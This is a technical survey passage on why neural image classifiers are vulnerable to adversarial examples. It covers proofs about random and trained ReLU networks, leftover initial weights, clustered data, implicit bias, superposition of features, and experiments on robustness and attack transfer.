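Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed a classification problem. According to Ilyas and colleagues' summary, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for it, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

A simplified version shows where the difference comes from. It has 10,000 inputs, each with a mean of +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner that doesn't know the means uses one positive example as its weight vector. Each weight is then the ideal value, 1, plus an error of about 5. These errors mostly cancel when the learner scores a new positive example. The score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the answer is almost always right.

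An attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can use the sign of each weight to choose the direction of the change, so the errors in the weights add up instead of cancelling. This lowers the score by about 20,000, more than enough to reverse it. If the learner averages 25 examples, the typical error in each weight falls from 5 to 1 and the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800, so the classifier is robust as well as accurate.

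Ilyas and colleagues think the need for more data follows from their explanation. If robust training discards the fragile patterns, each photograph contains less usable information, so learning the same classes takes more photographs.

Adversarial distillation trains a student network on altered images, using a robust teacher's class probabilities as targets. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, note that a more robust teacher often fails to make the student more robust and can even make it less so. They trace this to a consistent subset of the training images that the student cannot learn robustly. The teacher still gives confident targets for these images, and training on those targets harms the student's robustness.

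### How robust networks are in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks by the share of test images they still classify correctly after AutoAttack has altered them. A stronger attack might cause errors that AutoAttack misses, so the score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined in March 2026 scored 0%, and one of their robust networks scored 71.07%. The robust network still misclassified more than a quarter of the images, and Salvatore and colleagues conclude that, after a decade of work, networks remain far less robust than human vision. Robust networks also tend to have lower confidence on test photographs that they classify correctly, at 60 to 70%, whereas ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

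Ilyas and colleagues limited their ImageNet experiments to nine groups of animals because training robust networks on the full collection was difficult and took a great deal of computation. Paiton and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 indicated that making a network larger is not enough by itself to make it robust.

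## From 2020: proofs that ordinary training produces fragile networks

Ilyas and colleagues traced fragility to faint patterns that help predict the label. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ from the first section is instead fragile because it puts a large weight on an input that is always zero in its data. Since 2020, several groups have proved that gradient descent leaves or creates weaknesses in simple networks even when a robust network would fit the same data. The first of these proofs was about untrained networks with random weights.

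### Fragile from the start

Take a weighted sum $f(x) = w\cdot x$ of $d$ inputs, each of size about 1, so that $x$ has a length of about $\sqrt d$. If each weight is random with variance $1/d$, a usual starting choice, $w$ has a length of about 1. The output is also about 1, far below the largest possible value of $\sqrt d$, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given $x$. Moving $x$ against $w$ by a distance of

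$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|} \approx 1$$

brings the output to zero, and going slightly further changes its sign. For an image with 150,528 values, $\sqrt d$ is 388, so the change is about a quarter of one percent of the image's length.

The same step works on a network if the gradient hardly changes along it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already calculated how large gradients are before training, but a large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that a step along it changes the answer. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that following the gradient does change the answer for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They followed it in many tiny steps. Over the short distance required, only a few of the clearly active neurons switch off. The weight matrices, restricted to the neurons that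 remain active, still keep the gradient from shrinking towards zero, so the output moves steadily until its sign changes.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for random networks with one hidden layer, including very wide ones. For a smooth activation function, the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size, while the gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt d$ per unit of distance, apart from logarithmic factors. The network is therefore almost exactly linear over a step of length 1. A ReLU network's gradient jumps at the boundaries between affine regions, so the group had to bound its total change directly. For ReLU networks, they could also replace the gradient with a direction that is the same for every input.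 They regard their theorems as confirming the 2014 linear explanation in theory.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended this to any fixed number of layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). For a given input, a single step changes the sign of the output with high probability, and the ratio of its length to the input's is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt d$. Andrea Montanari and Yuchen Wu covered a wider range of activation functions for networks with one hidden layer in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022).

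Depth matters in these results. The constants grow with the number of layers, and Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some extremely deep random networks compute nearly the same output for every input, which leaves nothing to attack. Their proof for fixed depth assumes that even the narrowest layer has at least

$$(C\,\ell\,\log d_{\max})^{240\,\ell}$$

neurons, apart from a factor for the desired probability. Here $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ the largest width and $C$ an unspecified constant. If $C$ were 1 and $\log d_{\max}$ were 10, a single hidden layer would need $10^{240}$ neurons. The theorem establishes how the distance scales, but it doesn't apply to any network that someone could build.

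The newer theorems hold for every input and rely on properties of the network, whereas those of Shafahi and colleagues hold for every classifier because of how the images are spread. Daniely and Schacham consider the focus on networks an advantage, because the puzzle is why networks are fragile on tasks that people perform robustly.

A random network, however, has learned nothing, so the sign of its output is arbitrary. Training could increase the output relative to the gradient and so move the boundary away. In a small test of this, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with every digit scaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an adversarial example within a few units. Distances of this size match the theory for random networks, but they could have another cause in trained ones. Bartlett and colleagues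 left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in the same way.

### The weights that training never changes

Some weights in a trained network can keep their random starting values. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so a first-layer weight attached to one of them multiplies zero. Changing that weight has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent leaves it where it started. The weight affects the network's output only if someone changes the pixel, for example by adding a faint grey dot.

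Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved this for any directions that the data don't use. Tanay and Griffin had analysed such directions for linear classifiers, and David Stutz and colleagues had studied them experimentally in nonlinear ones. Adi Shamir and colleagues reported in 2021 that the boundaries of trained networks lie close to the data manifold, so a very small step off the manifold can cross them.

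The network has $m$ hidden neurons and no biases:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\mathrm{relu}(w_i\cdot x).$$

All training inputs lie in a flat subspace $P$ of the $d$-dimensional input space, and $\ell$ dimensions are left over. The starting weights in each $w_i$ have variance $1/d$. Each output weight $u_i$ is $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random, and training doesn't change it. With the cross-entropy loss $\log(1+e^{-yN(x)})$ for an example $x$ with label $y$, the gradient with respect to an active neuron's weights is

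$$\nabla_{w_i}\log\big(1+e^{-yN(x)}\big) = -\frac{y\,u_i}{1+e^{\,yN(x)}}\;x,$$

and for an inactive neuron it is zero. Every update to $w_i$ is therefore a multiple of a training input, or a sum of such multiples, and lies in $P$. The part of $w_i$ that is perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

For example, suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs but the data use only one. Training has set that input's weight to 1, and the other 999 weights are still random, with variance 1/1000. At a data point where the used input is 0.5 and the rest are 0, the output is 0.5. Lowering the used input by 0.5 brings the output to zero, but so does changing each unused input in proportion to its weight, typically by about 0.016. If the changes to the unused inputs must all be the same size, about 0.020 is enough.

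The second attack makes a far smaller change to each input, but both attacks have an L2 norm of 0.5 because the unused weights together have a length of about 1, just like the used weight. The second attack is small in the L2 norm as well only if the data is large compared with the output, as it is in the theorem's typical case. For example, if the used input is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ and its trained weight is 1/32, the output is 1. Reducing the output to zero then takes a change of 32 within the data's subspace but only 1 outside it.

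For the ReLU network, Melamed and colleagues first calculated the gradient at a point $x_0$ in $P$. If $k$ neurons are active there, the part of the gradient perpendicular to $P$ is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over those neurons. Which neurons are active depends only on the parts of the weights that lie in $P$, so the $\hat w_i$ are still independent random vectors, each with a squared length of about $\ell/d$. The sum has a length of about

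$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}}.$$

With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the gradient in the directions the data leave unused is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times its typical length. That typical length is 0.5 if half of the neurons are active and the data leave half of the dimensions unused. The network is steeper in the unused directions when the data occupy fewer dimensions.

A steep gradient might flatten out before the answer changes, so the group constructed a specific attack. For an input with a positive answer, it moves along

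$$\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i \;-\; \sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i.$$

Moving the input in this direction raises the weighted sums of the neurons that count against the answer and lowers those of the neurons that count for it. Each neuron's own term contributes about $\ell/d$ to its weighted sum, while the other neurons' terms contribute only about $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The neuron's own term therefore dominates if $\ell$ is sufficiently larger than $m$. The direction doesn't depend on the input, so a single pattern, with its sign and size adjusted, can change the answer for any data point.

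The required length is at most

$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that count against the answer. The output in this formula cannot grow very large at every training point, because the gradient of the loss fades exponentially once the network is right, and training practically stops.

The result is more useful for its mechanism than for its numbers, because its conditions are restrictive and its bound is loose. The proof needs $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 photographs. With four hidden neurons, one of which is active and counts against the answer, and half of the 3,072 dimensions unused, the change is guaranteed only to be no longer than 64 times the output. For an output of 1, that limit exceeds the length of a typical input, which is about 55.

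### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover random weights cause the problem, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues proved that the perpendicular gradient is proportional to the size of the starting weights. In the linear example, dividing these weights by ten raises the required change in each unused input from 0.016 to 0.16. Lowering the variance of the starting weights from $1/d$ to about $1/d^2$ makes the perpendicular gradient so small that it no longer indicates an attack much shorter than the input.

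L2 regularisation, or weight decay, has the same effect more gradually. It adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$ to the loss, so each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the unused parts of the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the training data does nothing to counteract this. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001, these parts shrink to a tenth of their starting size in about 2,300 steps.

In experiments with data on a line in the plane and on a plane in three dimensions, both remedies moved the boundary much further away in the unused direction. The group trained all the layers in the line experiments, so the effect doesn't depend on keeping the output weights fixed.

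This answers, in one simple setting, the question the first section left open about the coefficient 10. Such a coefficient is there before training, and gradient descent fails to remove it. The answer is incomplete for real networks. If leftover weights were the main cause of fragility, weight decay would nearly eliminate it. But in the 2013 experiments on MNIST, even very strong weight decay gave a linear classifier only limited protection and made it much less accurate.

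### Many clusters, one shared weakness

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, found a weakness that doesn't depend on the starting weights. They studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer, training both layers by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. As described earlier, once the loss is low enough, the weights of such a network converge in direction to a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem. At such a point, each neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, with nothing left over from the starting weights. This is compatible with the earlier result because the weights keep growing in the directions spanned by the training inputs, so a fixed leftover component eventually becomes negligible by comparison, though this can take an extremely long time.

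The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster has a label of +1 or −1, and its points are scattered with Gaussian noise around a centre at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. The centres are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. With enough room between the clusters, a classifier could be both accurate and robust.

The group proved that, with at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, every network that is a stationary point of the margin problem has a low error rate on new samples from the same distribution. In practice, that many examples ensures that every cluster is represented. The result holds for any number of hidden neurons, even if the network has far more weights than there are training examples. No learning method could succeed with many fewer examples, because a cluster's label cannot be inferred without an example from that cluster.

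They also proved that the same stationary points are fragile. Let $\mu_j$ be the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ its label. A change along

$$y_1\mu_1 + y_2\mu_2 + \dots + y_k\mu_k,$$

in the direction opposed to the correct label, alters the answer for almost every fresh example. Its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$, provided that each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters.

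A weighted sum shows where the $\sqrt k$ comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 100 exactly perpendicular centres, each 100 units from the origin, with half of the clusters in each class and no noise. A linear classifier that adds up the centres with their labels,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{j=1}^{100} y_j\,\mu_j\cdot x,$$

outputs exactly +1 or −1 at every centre. Now start at a centre with label +1 and move one unit in the wrong direction along each of the 100 centres' directions. Each unit lowers the output by 0.01, so together they bring it to 0. Because the directions are perpendicular, the total distance is only $\sqrt{100} = 10$. This is the accumulation of small changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels, but across clusters.

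A robust network uses one neuron for each cluster:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{100} y_j\,\mathrm{relu}\Big(\frac{4\,\mu_j\cdot x}{10{,}000} - 2\Big).$$

At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's neuron has the value $4 - 2 = 2$. The other neurons have weighted sums of −2, so they are inactive and small changes along their directions have no effect. The point has to move 50 units to lower the active neuron to zero. Frei and colleagues proved that a network built this way withstands changes of up to $\sqrt d/8$ with high probability when the clusters are noisy and $d$ is large.

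The architecture can represent this robust network, but training doesn't converge to it. In the trained network, all the clusters contribute to the output by amounts of the same order, and the network stays sensitive to all $k$ directions, much like the linear classifier. With more clusters, an attacker can combine more small changes. In the example, the linear classifier's boundary is 50 units away with 4 clusters, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. If the number of clusters stays fixed as $d$ grows, the theorem no longer shows that the trained network is less robust than the other one.

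The harmful direction depends only on the centres and their labels, so the same direction works for almost every input and for every network of this type that training can converge to, whatever its width or training sample. This proves, for these networks, the kind of transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had found between networks trained on different digit images.

A nearest-neighbour rule resists the attack. If the clusters are tight, it classifies new examples correctly, and only a change of the order of $\sqrt d$ can fool it. Bengio and colleagues had criticised such rules for needing an example near every new input. On these data the network also needs an example from every cluster, so its less local way of generalising gives it no advantage, and it is much easier to fool.

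The theorem applies only if the clusters are very distinct. With 150,528 inputs, exactly perpendicular centres and a noise of $1/\sqrt d$ per input, the formal condition permits up to 309 clusters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per input, so that a cluster is about as wide as its distance from the origin, the condition fails even for two clusters unless there are many more inputs. Under the condition, a linear classifier can also separate the two classes almost perfectly, which is not true of photographs.

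### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether another design could make training prefer the robust solution on almost the same data. They replaced the ReLU with

$$\frac{\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which they call pReLU. For $p = 1$ it is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ReLU's output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so a neuron responds less to inputs that point in a somewhat different direction.

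This changes where the neurons turn early in training, while their weights are still very small. A neuron that supports the positive class turns towards a weighted sum of the examples that activate it, in which each positive example has the weight $p\cos^{p-1}$. Suppose a neuron's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with one positive centre and 0.6 with another, perpendicular one. With $p = 1$, both centres have equal weight and the neuron turns towards their average. With $p = 3$, the weights are $3 \times 0.64 = 1.92$ and $3 \times 0.36 = 1.08$. Their ratio is 1.78, which is greater than the ratio of the cosines, 1.33, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre. With $p = 2$, the two ratios would be equal and the neuron would not turn.

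Min and Vidal then compared a classifier built from the average direction of each class with one that has a separate unit for each cluster. Both classify fresh draws accurately. If there are $K$ clusters with centres 1 unit from the origin, a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt K$ is enough to make the first classifier fail. The second, for $p$ of at least 2, fails at about $\sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$. For the 100 clusters above, with centres 100 units from the origin, those lengths are 10 and 71. Since 71 is half the distance between two centres, no classifier could withstand larger perturbations at both.

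These robustness theorems apply to classifiers that the two researchers specified directly. They conjectured that training from small weights finds the first kind of classifier with an ordinary ReLU and the second kind with $p$ of at least 3, as long as $p$ isn't too large. They proved the part about how neurons change direction early in training, for a simplified dataset with one example at each centre. In an experiment with 10 clusters, 1,000 inputs and 2,000 hidden neurons, the trained networks came close to the predicted classifiers.

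Min and Vidal trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish even from odd digits on MNIST, so each digit formed a natural cluster within its class. Larger values of $p$ made the networks more robust to max-norm attacks and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. But the neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest it comes from hidden representations that retain more variety within each class.

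The fragility that Frei and colleagues found therefore comes from combining ReLUs with gradient descent, and the data do not make it inevitable. A designer who knows that classes consist of many distinct clusters can choose units that keep those clusters apart.

Implicit bias still affects the outcome of adversarial training. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved that adversarially training a linear classifier by gradient descent with infinitely small steps leads to the weights with the smallest L2 norm among those that classify the altered training examples correctly. This preference can be wrong for max-norm attacks, because their damage grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a small L2 norm doesn't keep that sum small when there are many inputs.

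Suppose the true rule uses 4 of 10,000 inputs, each with weight 1. In the bounds that Tsilivis and colleagues use, the extra term for robustness is proportional to 4 for a learner that limits the sum of absolute weights, and to $2\sqrt{10{,}000} = 200$ for a learner that limits the L2 norm. When both the rule and the data involve most of the inputs, the two learners perform about equally well. In their experiments with deep networks on images, the choice of training algorithm mattered more as the allowed change to each image grew. This could be one reason networks often withstand attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones.

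### Is the network large enough?

A network might also be fragile because it has too few weights. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved, under certain assumptions, a lower bound on the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit, which is higher than the number needed just to fit the labels. As Melamed and colleagues summarise it, a network with few parameters cannot fit its training data exactly and also have a small Lipschitz constant, so it must be steep somewhere. Zhang and colleagues' construction for memorising labels is an example of a steep fit that uses few parameters.

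The bound gives a reason to use networks with more weights than memorisation requires, but it can't explain most adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues object that you can't tell from a large Lipschitz constant how the function behaves near ordinary inputs. Shalizi made a similar objection to the Lipschitz bounds of 2013. The bound also doesn't explain why attackers find adversarial examples so easily.

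Large size also doesn't guarantee robustness. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for any width, so a network trained on their clusters can be large enough to represent a robust solution and still converge to a fragile one. This agrees with Paiton and colleagues' comparison of network sizes on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks that stay inside the subspace

If adversarial examples existed only because of unused directions, attacks confined to the directions the data use should fail. Melamed and colleagues tested such attacks on three-layer networks. One dataset consisted of points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions, and the other of MNIST digits reduced to the 32 directions in which they vary most. The group divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained the networks and attacked 200 points from each dataset.

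Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to attacks perpendicular to the data subspace and to unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks confined to the subspace. Leftover weights therefore account for part of the fragility in these networks, and something else determines how well they withstand attacks within the subspace.

An attack inside the subspace may still lie off the data manifold, because most combinations of those 32 directions don't look like digits. In the cluster example, too, the harmful direction is a combination of the centres and so lies in the space they span, but the altered point ends up in the empty region between clusters. Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres are a clearer counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples exist only off the manifold, since the errors they found were on the spheres.

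The spheres also show why the theorem about unused directions is hard to extend to curved manifolds. A sphere in 500 dimensions has only one direction perpendicular to its surface at each point, but that direction changes from point to point, and the training examples together span the whole space. Gradient descent can therefore change every part of a first-layer weight vector. Melamed and colleagues describe the curved case as an open problem.

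Photographs probably lie between the two extremes. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. The data still vary slightly in many of the other directions, so training can adjust the corresponding weights, but usually slowly because the gradient is small. Traces of the random initial weights might therefore remain when training stops, even if longer training would remove them. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers also tilted along these low-variance directions.

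Convolutional networks raise a further difficulty for the argument about untouched weights, because their first layer doesn't have a separate weight for every pixel. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and it receives a gradient from every patch of every training image. Those patches surely vary in all 27 directions, so the argument cannot apply to the first layer. It could apply to later layers, where Kang and colleagues found that the representations of training images occupy only a few directions. But an attacker can exploit an unused direction there only if some small change to the image shifts its representation in that direction.

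## From 2022: many features stored in too few dimensions

The leftover random weights described in the previous section do harm in directions that the training data don't use. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described a weakness that could arise when a layer instead has too few directions for everything it represents. They mainly wanted to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the link to adversarial examples was a side result.

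They assume that a layer represents each feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, by a direction in the space of its activations. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the activations are

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots + x_nW_n = Wx,$$

where the vectors $W_i$ are the columns of the matrix $W$. A layer with $m$ neurons has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. Storing more features than the layer has dimensions is called superposition. The distributed representations of the early argument for depth let a few features describe many situations. Superposition also lets a few neurons hold many features.

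### Three features at 120 degrees

The toy model squeezes $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{relu}\big(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b\big).$$

The entry of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $W_i\cdot W_j$. A diagonal entry measures how strongly the layer stores feature $i$. An off-diagonal entry measures how much of feature $j$ leaks into the reading of feature $i$, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

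With three equally important features and two dimensions, the best arrangement that stores all three points them 120° apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

$$W^{\mathsf T}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $b = 0$, the model gives these results.

| Features | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
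| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model recovers a single active feature perfectly, because the ReLU removes the negative leakage. It recovers two active features at half strength, and three cancel one another out.

Whether sharing dimensions reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of three features is independently either 1 or 0. If each is active 10% of the time, storing all three in two dimensions gives an average squared error of 0.017. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average for the third gives an error of 0.09. If each is active 90% of the time, sharing gives an error of 2.3, while the alternative still gives 0.09. Superposition therefore reduces error when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

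Trained models behaved this way. Elhage and colleagues gave a model two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A model without the ReLU never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

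### How the overlaps add up

Natural inputs activate few features, so little activation leaks from one feature to another. An attacker can alter many features at once, choosing the changes so that all the leakage pushes in the same direction.

This matters more with many features than with three. One can arrange 102 features in 51 dimensions so that every pair overlaps by about 0.1 or −0.1. If three features are active with strength 1, the reading of any other feature changes by at most about 0.3, and a negative bias can suppress that. But an attacker can add 0.1 to every feature that overlaps positively with a chosen target and subtract 0.1 from those that overlap negatively. Each of these 101 changes raises the target's reading by only about 0.01, but together they raise it by about 1. Without superposition, they would not affect the target's reading.

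The choice of norm makes a large difference. If the limit is 0.1 per feature, superposition makes the attack on the target about eleven times stronger, since changing the target alone moves its reading by only 0.1. But the 101 changes together have an L2 norm of 1, and an attacker with that L2 limit could change the target alone by 1. The best L2 attack changes both the target and the other features, and is only $\sqrt2$ times as strong as changing the target alone. In general, when $n$ feature vectors of length 1 are spread evenly in $m$ dimensions, the L2 factor is $\sqrt{n/m}$, so the squared error grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

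Elhage and colleagues found something close to this. They attacked their models with changes of up to 10% of the average input's L2 norm. As superposition set in, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. They pointed out that more data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other convincing explanations don't involve it.

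### Intervening in both directions

This correlation does not establish whether superposition causes fragility. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, where they could measure superposition exactly.

To test one direction, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity. Sparser data led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were more vulnerable. Sparsity also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should make the models less vulnerable, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs can transmit an attack.

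They also tested the other direction by training models on equal parts of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Adversarial inputs activated many overlapping features in the ordinary model but few in the robust one.

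The number of features per dimension did not fully explain how vulnerable a model was. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, and robust models often withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of the same number of features are less vulnerable than others.

Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, some of them adversarially. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they estimated them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the list. Each position in the list counts as one estimated feature. At a fixed number of nonzero entries, the reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take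 as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but adversarial training might leave activations that vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the features are arranged.

They also counted active features. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 on average, images altered by a many-step attack activated 351, and images altered by a single gradient-sign step activated 128. The many-step result fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features, but the single-step attack evidently doesn't need to do so in those layers.

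In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether doing so affects robustness. They still consider superposition a possible main cause of adversarial examples in general.

### Predicting the attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked which changes succeed and why they transfer. Their artificial task has $k$ classes. Each input lists amounts of evidence for the classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total, so they could recalculate it after any change to the input. The network compresses the input $x$ to $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and scores class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$.

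To move an input from class $a$ to class $b$, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. A change $\delta$ raises it by

$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot W_e\,\delta,$$

which, for a given L2 norm, is largest when

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\mathsf T}(w_b - w_a).$$

In the trained networks, the evidence for class $c$ enters $h$ along roughly the same direction $w_c$ that the network uses to read it. The attack should therefore change the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_b - w_a)$. If all the class vectors are perpendicular, this product is zero for every class except $a$ and $b$. If they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for other classes, which should have no bearing on the choice between $a$ and $b$.

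Two arrangements of three classes in two dimensions behave very differently. If the vectors are 120° apart, the score of class $i$ is

$$1.5\,x_i - 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3).$$

Every score falls by the same amount, so the right class always has the highest score and no adversarial example exists. The overlaps that distort the reconstruction of several active features are harmless when the network only has to rank them.

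Stevinson and colleagues make a related point using the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). With these vectors, the score of class 1 exceeds that of class 2 by $x_1 - x_2 + 1.41\,x_3$, although $x_3$ should be irrelevant. This difference grows fastest in the direction (1, −1, 1.41). If the evidence is (0.5, 0.8, 0), class 2 is correct. A step of length 0.16 in that direction changes the evidence to about (0.58, 0.72, 0.11). Class 2 still has the most evidence, but class 1 now has the highest score. Giving class 1 the most evidence would take a step longer than 0.21. Superposition therefore makes adversarial examples possible, but whether they exist depends on how the vectors are arranged.

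Gradient search found attacks close to the direction that the formula predicts. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random directions. In a linear network, however, the formula is the gradient of the score difference, so a search that follows gradients should find it with or without superposition. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that superposition causes the attacks. The formula does extend the linear explanation of 2014 by explaining why the gradient contains irrelevant inputs.

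The more informative experiments varied the amount of superposition. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial example. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy under attack, with changes of up to 0.2, for networks with fewer dimensions than classes.

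| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Moving right along a row also increases the total number of classes, which brings the largest amounts of evidence closer together and makes the task itself more sensitive to small changes. But the number of classes cannot explain the whole decline, because accuracy was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions.

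### Shared arrangements and transfer

Rotating all the vectors in the compressed layer doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the best attack either. Two networks whose arrangements of features differ only by a rotation are therefore vulnerable to the same attacks. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that correlations in the data determine how similar the arrangements are, because training keeps features that often occur together from interfering with each other.

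They compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to be active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

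This could explain how adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different halves of the MNIST digits. Both halves contain the same correlations, so both networks could have arranged their features similarly. Ilyas and colleagues also attribute transfer to what the data have in common, but they argue that the patterns themselves are fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

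### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Real classifiers often have more classes than dimensions in their last hidden layer. ResNet-18, for instance, computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. Stevinson and colleagues varied the ratio of classes to dimensions by inserting a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches.

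They used the overlaps between class vectors to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. For example, an attack that changed an image's classification from "truck" to "car" also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse". For CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer, because it made the representations vary in fewer directions.

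If these overlaps were the main source of fragility, widening the layer should have made the networks more robust. It hardly did.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, changes up to 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

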